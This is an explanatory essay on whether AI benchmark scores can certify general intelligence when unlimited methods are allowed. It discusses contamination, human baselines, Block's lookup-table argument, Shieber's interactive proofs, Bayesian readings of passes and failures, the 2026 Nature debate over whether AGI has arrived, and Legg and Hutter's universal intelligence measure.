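# Can benchmark scores certify general intelligence when any method is allowed?

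## What a benchmark score is and what it is asked to prove

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with one another and often with people. Many benchmarks measure only one kind of work, such as school mathematics, programming, or recognising objects in photographs. Others are meant to track progress toward general intelligence, meaning ability that extends across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A machine with general intelligence at about the human level would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, so much of the argument about whether a given system qualifies relies on benchmark scores.

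At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another. It did not claim that the model was AGI.

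Disputes like this raise the general question of what a score proves if the rules allow any method of getting it. One developer might reach a given score by building a system that copes well with novelty, while another might reach the same score by preparing a system for that one test, with more data, computing power and human help than any human candidate gets.

### How a benchmark works

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes four ways to measure how well a machine does something. Human judges can rate its output, or engineers can analyse its code to work out what it will do. The machine can also play against opponents or take a benchmark, which is a test with known answers. Chollet credits benchmarks with driving much of the progress in AI, because every team faces the same test and any team can repeat it at little expense.

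A simple case is a program that tells cats from dogs. Its developers train it on a large collection of labelled photographs, the training set. Then they run it on photographs it has never processed, the test set, and score it by the share it labels correctly. Scoring rules can be more elaborate. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, and ARC Prize scores a system on how few moves it needs as well as on whether it finishes.

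The two sets have to stay apart because a system that has already seen a question may simply reproduce the answer. This separation is hard to guarantee for models that learn from enormous quantities of text. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) points out that once somebody describes a benchmark publicly, its contents are likely to end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. The usual remedy is a hidden test set, whose questions the organisers keep from developers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends private test sets for this reason, along with an independent third party to audit the tasks and results.

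A hidden test set solves only part of the problem, because developers usually still know what kind of questions to expect and can prepare for them. Chollet makes this complaint about GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. He argues that adding more tasks broadened the test, but that developers knew every task in advance. He proposes a stricter standard, developer-aware generalization, which requires success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

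Most scores also need a human baseline to be interpretable, and the choice of humans matters a good deal. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level, which leaves out the people who failed it. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the machine. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge a program's English prose against that of fluent, literate people. A translation program could easily beat the median member of the public and lose to every professional translator, so whether it counts as "human-level" depends on the baseline.

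### Five terms, and a French exam

Arguments about what a score means keep returning to five terms, and a student sitting a French exam has a rough equivalent of each.

Skill is how well a system performs a particular task at a particular time, like the student's mark on the day. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it encounters the task. For example, a student who grew up speaking Spanish already half-knows much of the vocabulary when starting French. Experience is the relevant information a system receives while learning, such as the student's lessons and past papers. The harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory and the input it receives at each step. In an exam, this corresponds to the dictionary, the scrap paper, and whether the questions arrive one at a time or all together. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering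 rather than during training, much as a student may think for ten seconds or ten minutes before writing.

Two students with the same mark on a French exam may be equally skilled but have had very different preparation. One may have known Spanish and taken six years of French lessons, while the other started in January. Teachers know this and adjust for it without much thought, partly because the range of possible students is narrow and none of them has read every French exam ever printed.

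### What the rules can leave open

Machines can use a far wider range of methods than people can to reach a score. An evaluation allows unconstrained methods when its rules do not limit the resources used to produce a score. There are at least six such resources.

Programmers can work out the solution themselves and hand-code it into the system. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Chollet argues that with this approach, the developers, who can study the puzzles beforehand, are the ones solving the test.

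Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raise a student's score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, by 115 points. A language model can train on far more practice material and old tests than any student could memorise in that time.

Roitblat gives a good example of what sheer computing power can replace. Two opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard, and the question is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A person may notice that every domino covers one black and one red square, but the missing corners were the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. A fast enough computer can get the same answer by trying every arrangement, although even an uncut board allows over 12 million of them, and only the person's method applies immediately to a bigger board.

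**Number of attempts.** Burnell and colleagues note that a model can produce very different results when given the same task several times. Suppose a system solves a problem one time in five, and its attempts are independent. If the rules allow ten attempts and give credit for any success, its chance of getting credit rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even though the system hasn't improved.

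Supporting software can change what a question tests. A question about a historical event tests memory in a closed system, but Burnell and colleagues observe that it tests the ability to search the internet when the system has a search engine.

Roitblat discusses a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues that compared a language model's medical diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could consult a model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt, or written instructions, for the model working alone, while the physicians who used a model wrote their prompts in minutes. In Roitblat's view, the experiment therefore compared prompts. That might reasonably not matter to a hospital that could reuse the good prompt for every patient. Roitblat also counts the choice of network design, the training method and much else as human help, and credits the machine with little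 beyond adjusting its own parameters. That seems too strict, because help distorts a score only when it is aimed at that particular test, and much of this work is the same whichever test the model takes.

All of these resources are legitimate in themselves. People also bring priors and practice to exams, and a company building a useful product should use everything it can get. Whether the resources matter depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

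### Three claims a score may support

The most modest claim is that the system does this task, including on new examples of the same kind, such as photographs of cats that were not in the training set. Chollet calls this local generalization, or robustness. He considers task performance a "perfectly appropriate" measure if the task is all anyone wants from the system. Roitblat, who is otherwise critical of benchmarks, agrees that if the aim is to find cancer in X-ray images, a benchmark of X-ray images is the right test, and it matters little whether the machine reads them as a radiologist would. The test still has to resemble the job. Morris and colleagues warn that a system may do worse in use than on a benchmark, for instance because ordinary users cannot write the prompts that get the best results from it.

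A bolder claim is that the system will also do related tasks that its makers did not specifically prepare it for. Chollet calls this broad generalization, or flexibility. One of his examples is a household robot that can make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. Testing this ability requires taking the robot to unfamiliar kitchens, because repeated success in the laboratory kitchen does not show that it can make coffee elsewhere.

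The boldest claim is that the system is generally intelligent, meaning it can handle new tasks across roughly the whole range that people can, including tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has seen before. Certifying general intelligence means establishing this claim. Morris and colleagues point out that one can disprove it by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But nobody can list all the tasks a general intelligence could do, so no finite test covers them. They propose a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding new tasks. In their view, a system that passed most of it, including the new tasks, would count as general for practical purposes, and any failures nobody had found would be too odd to matter. They decline to say what percentage would be enough.

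People easily move from the modest claim to the boldest one, a habit that comes from dealing with other people. As Chollet says, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and that ability will also be useful for other tasks. A machine may have learned chess in a quite different way.

### Two ideas of what AGI is

Even with a perfect test, researchers could disagree about whether a system is AGI, because they define AGI differently. Most of their definitions fall into two groups.

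Performance definitions classify a system by what it can do. The most developed is the "Levels of AGI" scheme, which Morris and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2023. Its first principle is to judge capabilities rather than processes, so an AGI need not think or understand as people do. The scheme rates systems on depth of performance and breadth of tasks. For depth, a system is Emerging if it matches or slightly beats an unskilled person, Competent at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th, Exceptional at the 99th, and Superhuman if it beats everyone. For breadth, it is either narrow or general. In 2023, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was already Superhuman but narrow, while ChatGPT was general but only Emerging. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026),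 a paper on how to judge AGI claims, observes that the scheme offers no single threshold and that there is no agreed procedure for changing its levels or benchmarks later.

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a threshold of sorts, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's newer principles give AGI less prominence, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but Franzen (2026) still quoted the charter's wording when covering the Astra launch in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Morris and colleagues like that the charter's definition does not depend on how a system works, but they doubt that economic value captures everything people mean by intelligence. They also note that a system able to do valuable work might never do any, for legal or social reasons. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks,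 Song and colleagues, 2025) also defines AGI by a threshold, but measures systems against human cognitive abilities.

Learning definitions equate intelligence with how well a system acquires abilities it does not yet have. Chollet traces the idea to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that a machine might learn as a child does, and to John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s. Chollet himself defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what a system knew at the start and how much practice it had. ARC Prize, whose benchmarks grew out of his paper, reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn every skill open to people, and learn it "as efficiently as a human can". The efficiency requirement excludes a system that could eventually master every human skill but needed ten thousand years of practice for each.

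*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) divides the field between outward performance and inner process. Chollet's definition does not fit this division well, because measuring how much practice a system needs requires only a record of what went in, without looking inside the system. The families also overlap. Morris and colleagues count the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality, on the sensible ground that nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use.

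The performance and learning definitions differ on whether it matters how much prior knowledge and experience a system needed to reach its score. Suppose two systems both score 90% on the same hidden test, one after a hundred practice problems and the other after a hundred million. Under a performance definition, they are equal at this task, and the remaining question is how many other tasks each can do. Under a learning definition, the score has to be judged relative to the system's priors and experience, so without a record of those it cannot establish general intelligence. Someone who holds a learning definition will therefore reject a score achieved by unrestricted methods as a certificate almost by definition, while someone who holds a performance definition will want to know more about the test.

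Choosing a definition still leaves problems. Those who define intelligence by performance have to rule out contamination, since a memorised answer does not demonstrate the ability the question was meant to measure. They also have to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system, tools included. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, and admit the awkward consequence that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Those who define intelligence by learning have to show breadth, because a system could learn one family of puzzles as efficiently as a person and be slow at everything else. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It describes the benchmark's games as tightly bounded in scope and format, with fixed mechanics and closed-ended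 goals.

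## The argument that a score does not show how it was earned

ARC Prize refuses to treat a near-perfect score on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, as proof of AGI. This position follows from an argument that its founder, Chollet, published in 2019, years before the benchmark existed. He objects that people interpret a machine's score as they would a person's. Philosophers had been debating a similar point since at least 1981, when the test was conversation. The argument still has able opponents, four of whom wrote in *Nature* in February 2026 that human-level machine intelligence had already arrived.

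### Why the inference works for people

A person who plays excellent chess must have learned it using abilities that are useful elsewhere too. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, said these include planning, evaluation, memory and several kinds of learning, such as learning from books. The person's chess is therefore evidence of these abilities, which would probably also let them learn bookkeeping or Portuguese.

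A machine's skill at a task does not show that it has the abilities a person would need for that task. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, played by searching through possible moves and needed little else on Newell's list. Newell had correctly described what chess demands of people, but it was a mistake to assume that a machine needs the same abilities to play it. Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI, which called for machines to do tasks that "would require intelligence if done by humans", leaves open whether a machine needs intelligence to do them. Chollet concludes that skill at a task does not by itself demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of other tasks.

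Roitblat identifies the logical error as affirming the consequent. If Anna has a key, she can get into the house. Anna is in the house, but it does not follow that she has a key, because she may have climbed through a window. Similarly, a generally intelligent system would pass the test, but a system that passes may have used a method that works only for that test. Human candidates cannot use most such methods because their memories are too small and their lives too short, so examiners seldom have to consider this possibility.

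Chollet describes two ways a machine can score well without being intelligent. One relies on prior knowledge, as when an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ puzzle and hand-codes the solution, as Evans did with ANALOGY. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. The engineer is intelligent because she could do the same for many types of puzzle she has never seen, while her program can solve only this one.

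The other way to get a high score relies on data. A table could store screens from a video game, each with the right move, and respond to a new screen by finding the nearest stored one and returning its move. Such a table learns, and it generalizes a little, since it can handle a new screen if it has stored a similar one. The rule for measuring distance determines how similar the screen must be, and adding data doesn't change that rule. But developers can generate unlimited examples for any video game, so they can fill the table so densely that every new screen has a close neighbour, and the table can then reach any level of skill. If the rules of the game change, the developers have to fill the table again.

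*Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the argument with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. The table cannot supply 13 × 12, but a child who knows how to multiply can work it out. Both would get full marks on an exam with no questions beyond 12 × 12.

In 2019 Chollet thought that neural networks were not far from being lookup tables. He allowed that later ones might generalize much better, but held that high skill alone could never show that they did. The argument does not depend on his opinion of any particular system. It requires only that a shortcut to the score exists and that the rules permit it. For the same reason, the argument cannot show that a high-scoring system lacks general intelligence, since the system may have it even when a shortcut exists.

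### A machine that has every answer

Ned Block considered the most extreme version of the table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was writing about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He mainly argued against the idea behind the test, that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it.

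Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation two parties could type in an hour. The number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A large, well-funded team picks out those in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

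Block's machine would pass every one-hour Turing test, but he credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, someone on the team that programmed it thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a position he calls psychologism. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many classes in the philosophy of AI now start from his argument.

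Block does not require intelligent beings to think like humans. He imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for their journals, but whose minds work quite differently from human minds, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He does rule out a process that merely passes on intelligence from somewhere else. In another of his examples, Jones plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant games are no evidence that Jones is brilliant.

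One objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block puts the number of conversations at about 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ entries even for exchanges of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Block replies that he is refuting a definition of intelligence, and that such a definition fails if an unintelligent machine could satisfy it in even one possible world, including one where matter is infinitely divisible and the tapes fit inside a head.

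Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants the logical point but argues that it makes no practical difference. He uses an idea from computer science, the interactive proof, in which a questioner asks random questions until the chance of being fooled is negligible. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to less than half of all possible lines of conversation. The chance that it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A judge can therefore infer a general capacity from a sample.

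Shieber then asks how long a memorizing machine could sustain a conversation, given that its table grows exponentially with the conversation's length. He derives a generous upper limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits on all possible storage from the age of the universe and the smallest volume that could hold a bit. English carries about one bit per character, and the base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is roughly 670, so a table as big as the universe would fail after about 670 characters. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. If his storage estimate were wrong by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would rise only to about 800 words. Shieber lowered the limit to a few seconds in a later paper, which he summarises in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

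So within physical limits, a pass in open conversation is overwhelming evidence against Block's machine. This argument gives less support to benchmark scores, because Shieber's proof requires secret questions that the judge draws at random from everything a person might say. He warns of the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the program can handle and an outsider cannot tell this from the transcript. Anyone who reads a published score is in the same position as that outsider. Most benchmarks also cover a far smaller space than conversation does, and the answer key to a thousand multiple-choice questions takes up less storage than a photograph.

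Ruling out a complete table does not rule out every unintelligent method, as Shieber accepts. Block had already proposed a hybrid that combined a modest stock of stored conversations with some tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words and turning them into questions. He observed that people in a long test get bored and give irrelevant replies, which makes it easier for a machine to do as well as they do. Chollet's nearest-neighbour table also needs fewer entries than a complete table.

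### What the examiner contributes

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a good enough examiner could detect the lack from that behaviour alone.

*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) builds a theory on this dependence. The theory is modeled on pseudorandomness, the idea in computer science that a sequence is random enough if a given observer cannot tell it from a truly random one. For example, two people can toss a coin to settle who goes first, as long as both rely on eyesight. If one of them has sensors and a computer fast enough to work out how the coin will land, the toss is no longer random enough, even though the coin is the same.

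They treat claims of intelligence in the same way. An evaluator *e* puts a series of questions to a model *g*, then accepts or rejects it as having some capability *μ*, such as answering medical questions correctly. The quantity of interest is

|Pr[*e* accepts *g*] − Pr[*e* accepts *μ*]|,

the difference between how often the evaluator accepts the model and how often it accepts the real capability. If this is no larger than some small number ε, the evaluator cannot tell them apart. A learning system is pseudointelligent, relative to a class of evaluators, if it reaches that point with high probability for every capability in a stated class, having learned each one from a limited number of samples.

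On this account, the claim that a model is intelligent is incomplete unless it specifies which capabilities and which evaluator, with how much data and computing power. A fixed benchmark is a weak evaluator because it uses a set list of questions and accepts any system that gives the listed answers, including one that has learned a simple shortcut. Murty and colleagues recommend that spending on evaluation rise with spending on models. They leave the mathematics of how much to later work, so for now the theory is more useful for wording claims precisely than for checking them.

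### How far a pass should move an estimate

A score can be evidence of general intelligence without proving it, and probability theory can measure how strong that evidence is. To use invented figures, suppose someone looking at 1,000 AI systems believes that 200 of them are generally intelligent, and so gives each one a probability of 0.2 before the test. If a generally intelligent system passes 95% of the time, 190 of those 200 would pass.

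How much a pass raises the probability that a system is generally intelligent depends on how many of the other 800 systems also pass. If the rules are so loose that 60% of them do, that adds 480 passes, and only 190 of the 670 systems that passed are generally intelligent. A pass then raises the probability only from 20% to about 28%. If the test is so well protected that only 5% of the other systems pass, they add just 40 passes, and the probability rises to 190 out of 230, or about 83%.

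| Non-general systems that pass | Probability of general intelligence after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 3% |
| 5% | 83% | 1% |

The two cases have the same score but differ in how often systems without general intelligence would reach it. Leaderboards don't show that rate, so someone has to estimate it from the rules of the test and what the developers did. Any resource that the rules do not limit, whether practice data or computing power, is likely to raise that rate.

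The right-hand column shows why ARC Prize and others treat failure on a benchmark as evidence against general intelligence but don't treat success as proof of it. A failure lowers the probability to 3% or less in both rows, because general systems rarely fail, however often other systems do. Lukas Donkers, a game developer for ARC-AGI-3, told the games newsletter Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the benchmark would not mean AGI had arrived, but that as long as it was unsolved, one could be "very confident" that AGI had not arrived. Gregory Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, argues in the same article that there is no AGI because people can do these problems and AI cannot, and he calls this claim falsifiable.

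The reading is logically sound, but it relies on the assumption that 95% of general systems would pass. A general system may fail because the time limit is too short or because the supporting software leaves out information it needs. If such problems meant that only half of general systems passed, a failure on the stricter test would lower the probability that a system is general from 20% to about 12%, which is far from ruling it out. Block makes the same allowance for the Turing test, where one can always ask whether a failure had some irrelevant cause.

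When Donkers gave that interview, no leading model had scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Speaking for himself, he predicted that only a system from "a completely new paradigm" would ever solve it, and that no big laboratory would do so by spending more money and computing power. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a near-perfect score with one of its two sets of supporting software. Anyone who shared his view beforehand now has to decide whether Astra is something new or the test was easier to pass without general intelligence than they thought, and the score is consistent with both explanations.

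### What an open test encourages people to build

Chollet thinks this problem harms the people who produce the results at least as much as those who read them. Once a field has settled on an objective, he argues, the search for a solution will take every shortcut the objective allows, whether a training algorithm is adjusting a network or researchers are deciding what to try next.

Suppose a team has six months before a competition. It could collect more practice puzzles, which will reliably add 20 points, or work on a better way of learning from few examples, which might add 5 points or none. A leaderboard that records only the score rewards the team for collecting puzzles. Other teams notice, and by the next year everybody is collecting puzzles. The scores climb, and outsiders mistake this for progress toward general intelligence and fund more of the same work. By then the scores give a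 wrong picture of the field, and chasing them has also changed what its researchers work on.

Chollet supports his argument with real cases. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, winning models are often so specialised to the contest that nobody can use them on the practical problem behind it. Image classifiers have learned to rely on surface textures, because textures were enough for the benchmark. He objects that such work teaches researchers nothing about how to achieve generality, however good the scores. That is too strong as a general rule, since researchers can learn a good deal from finding out how much a crude method can do. But he is right that researchers cannot tell from the score whether they have learned anything about generality.

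The probabilities also change as a test becomes better known. Few developers prepare for an obscure test, so a high score on it is some evidence of general intelligence. If the test becomes famous, and prizes and valuations come to depend on it, more of the systems that take it will have been prepared for it specifically. The same benchmark could easily move from the 5% row to the 60% row within two years.

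A benchmark's label also matters, because a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property its users say it measures. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes a warning by Raji and colleagues that presenting a benchmark as general-purpose misdirects the design of tasks and invites misuse of the models that do well on it. It also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who remark of models passing the bar exam that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds it somewhat ironic that researchers now base grand claims about general intelligence on predictive benchmarks, which they originally adopted to get away from such claims and toward narrow problems they could measure. It says that the more abstract the conclusion drawn from a score, the more conditions must hold to link the two,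 and that each condition needs its own evidence.

A defender of open rules has a good answer to part of this argument, which is that shortcuts win only while they are easier to build than real intelligence. Block described his machine as substituting memory for intelligence, and Shieber's calculation shows how impractical that becomes when the conversation can go anywhere. If a benchmark were broad enough and kept changing, the easiest way to do well on it might be to build a system with general abilities, and competition would then push developers in that direction. An open test therefore selects for shortcuts only to the extent that its design allows them. Chollet's complaint applies fully to narrow tests with a known format, which include most of the benchmarks he was criticising.

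### Moving goalposts, and the view that only capability counts

Many AI researchers have heard this argument before and are tired of it. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" said that this was not thinking. People call this pattern the AI effect. Reed, whom Chollet also cites, complained that people would consider him very bright if he beat the world chess champion, but that they stop considering a machine intelligent as soon as anyone understands how it does the same thing.

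Chollet replies that the complaint confuses a process with its product. The intelligence needed to build a chess program belongs to the people who build it. In a human player, process and product come together because the same mind learns the game and plays it. This is a fair account of why chess lost its standing as a test. Before there were good chess programs, it was reasonable to guess that a machine without general abilities would almost never play well. Deep Blue showed that this guess was wrong, so it was fair to reconsider the test.

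But the complaint does succeed against a critic who takes every pass as proof that the test never required intelligence. Such a critic in effect assumes that non-general systems would pass 100% of the time, so no result could ever count in a machine's favour. Critics can avoid this by saying in advance which result would change their minds, and under what conditions. Kamradt's claim at least does this for the negative case, and he has also said that a system able to do anything a human can would be "basically AGI".

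A deeper disagreement is whether the method should matter at all. As Shieber puts it, some philosophers think intelligence is like a cold. A boy can cough and stay in bed and still be faking, because a real cold involves a germ. Others think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has talked to somebody in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only pretending to be fluent so he can win a scholarship, because fluency doesn't require anything hidden behind the speaking.

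This view fits Morris and colleagues' principle of judging capabilities rather than processes. It is plainly right for many purposes, such as finding cancer in X-ray images. It is also reason enough to drop the demand that machines think the way people do, though Block never made that demand.

But fluency in Italian also covers conversations Pietro did not have in that hour, about plumbing or football, for example. The listener infers that he could manage those from a sample, and the inference is safe because hardly anybody could get through an hour of unplanned Italian without being fluent. If it came out that Pietro had received the questions a week earlier and memorized the answers, even a listener who cared only about capability would want to talk to him again. His method matters here only because it affects what he could do tomorrow. So the capability view is right, or at least defensible,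 about what intelligence is, but people who hold it still have to consider how a system earned its score. They could ignore this only if a test covered every task anyone cared about, and no such test exists for general intelligence.

### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

The most prominent recent statement of the capability view is the *Nature* comment "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they take this to require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth in each, but not perfect knowledge,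 which few people have even in their own specialty, or mastery of every cognitive task, which nobody has. Nor must the system surpass human ability or work like a human brain, which they regard as only one kind of cognitive architecture.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels of increasing difficulty. The lowest is passing the Turing test. In a March 2025 study at the same university, judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans. The next level is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is making revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever do. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels, which is more than people require before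 calling another person intelligent.

Their main argument is that it is biased to ask more of machines than of people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that people judge one another's understanding by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, not by looking inside one another's heads: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." They argue similarly that the vast quantities of training text should not count against the models, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

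The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered the charge of bias in the comments under the Daily Nous article. He began with the lookup table, which handles any typed task and has no intelligence, but his more useful point was about evidence. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but it is not enough for someone who knows that many people have been working hard to make things that look like apples. Wanting more evidence in that situation is not bias against the apples. When a human being answers, an observer already knows a good deal about how the answers came about, including that the person has not memorised most of the internet.

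Chen and colleagues are right to demand the same rule of inference for people and machines, but wrong to expect the same score to support the same conclusion about both. A person without general abilities would very seldom pass such tests, while a machine without them might pass quite often. The chess master example has a related weakness. The two masters are equally good at chess, but anyone betting on which would learn a new game faster would pick the one who reached that level in a year.

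Chen and colleagues have a stronger argument when they appeal to the accumulation of evidence, and the lookup table does little to answer it. Suppose there are ten tests like the loose one that 60% of non-general systems pass, each on a quite different subject. If passing one made a non-general system no more likely to pass another, only about 0.6% of those systems would pass all ten, compared with about 60% of the general ones. Starting from 20%, the probability of general intelligence after ten passes would be about 96%, so ten mediocre tests would provide stronger evidence than one good one. But if a single method, such as training on every published exam, gets a system through all ten as easily as through one, the other nine add practically nothing and the probability stays near 28%. For any actual model, the probability presumably lies somewhere between, and estimating it requires knowing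 how much the model's successes have in common.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, published a reply in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. Their longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI and of overlooking how easily developers can game benchmarks. In their view, AGI always meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. They cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. They also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including new ones, though no one concluded that the birds could reason flexibly about people.

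The reply is strongest on gaming, where its argument is essentially Chollet's. It is less convincing when it infers a lack of intelligence from a difference in process, since such a difference alone proves little, as Block's Martians show. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this as a divergence hidden beneath matching outputs. But an examiner can observe overconfidence from outside, and the study shows that a more searching test separated systems that a cruder one had grouped together, as Murty and colleagues would expect.

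Their list of what models could not do is also out of date. They wrote that models struggled with long chains of reasoning, and they played down early solutions to open mathematical problems from a collection associated with Paul Erdős as quick recombinations of existing techniques. Both judgements were about the models of early 2026, and AI has advanced a long way since then, especially in mathematics. This does not weaken the objection about method, which never depended on the scores being low.

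Some philosophers doubt that the *Nature* question has a single answer. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that machines will continue to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and will make surprising errors even in their strong subjects. People's results on different intelligence tests correlate, so an examiner can make a reasonable guess about how someone who did well on a few tests would do on the rest. If machine abilities are as uneven as the paper suggests, an examiner can't make the same guess about a machine, and the accumulated evidence will have to include the tasks on which machines are most likely to fail.

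## Measures of intelligence that count prior knowledge and practice

A formula can cover every task, which no real test does. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a machine's intelligence as its performance across every environment a computer could simulate, whatever method it uses. In 2019, Chollet proposed a different formula, which compares a system's skill with the knowledge it started with and the practice it needed. Nobody can calculate either quantity for a real system, but the formulas are still useful because they show what someone would have to know, besides the score, to tell a good learner from a well-prepared one.

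### Performance in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter condensed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward on each turn, and the agent responds with an action. Nearly any game, puzzle or exam fits this framework. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if it is right. One head is the best guess for fair coins, but an agent that notices a strong bias can do better by changing its guess.

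There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight them by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop can print it, while a trillion random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. If K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the agent's universal intelligence is

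Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Like IQ tests, the weighting favours agents that prefer simple explanations. When asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everybody answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but no examiner would accept that answer.

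Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, a single, fairly complex environment with little weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation. Learning quickly raises an agent's score, because an agent that is slow to understand an environment loses reward in the meantime. The amount of computation an agent uses doesn't affect its score. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

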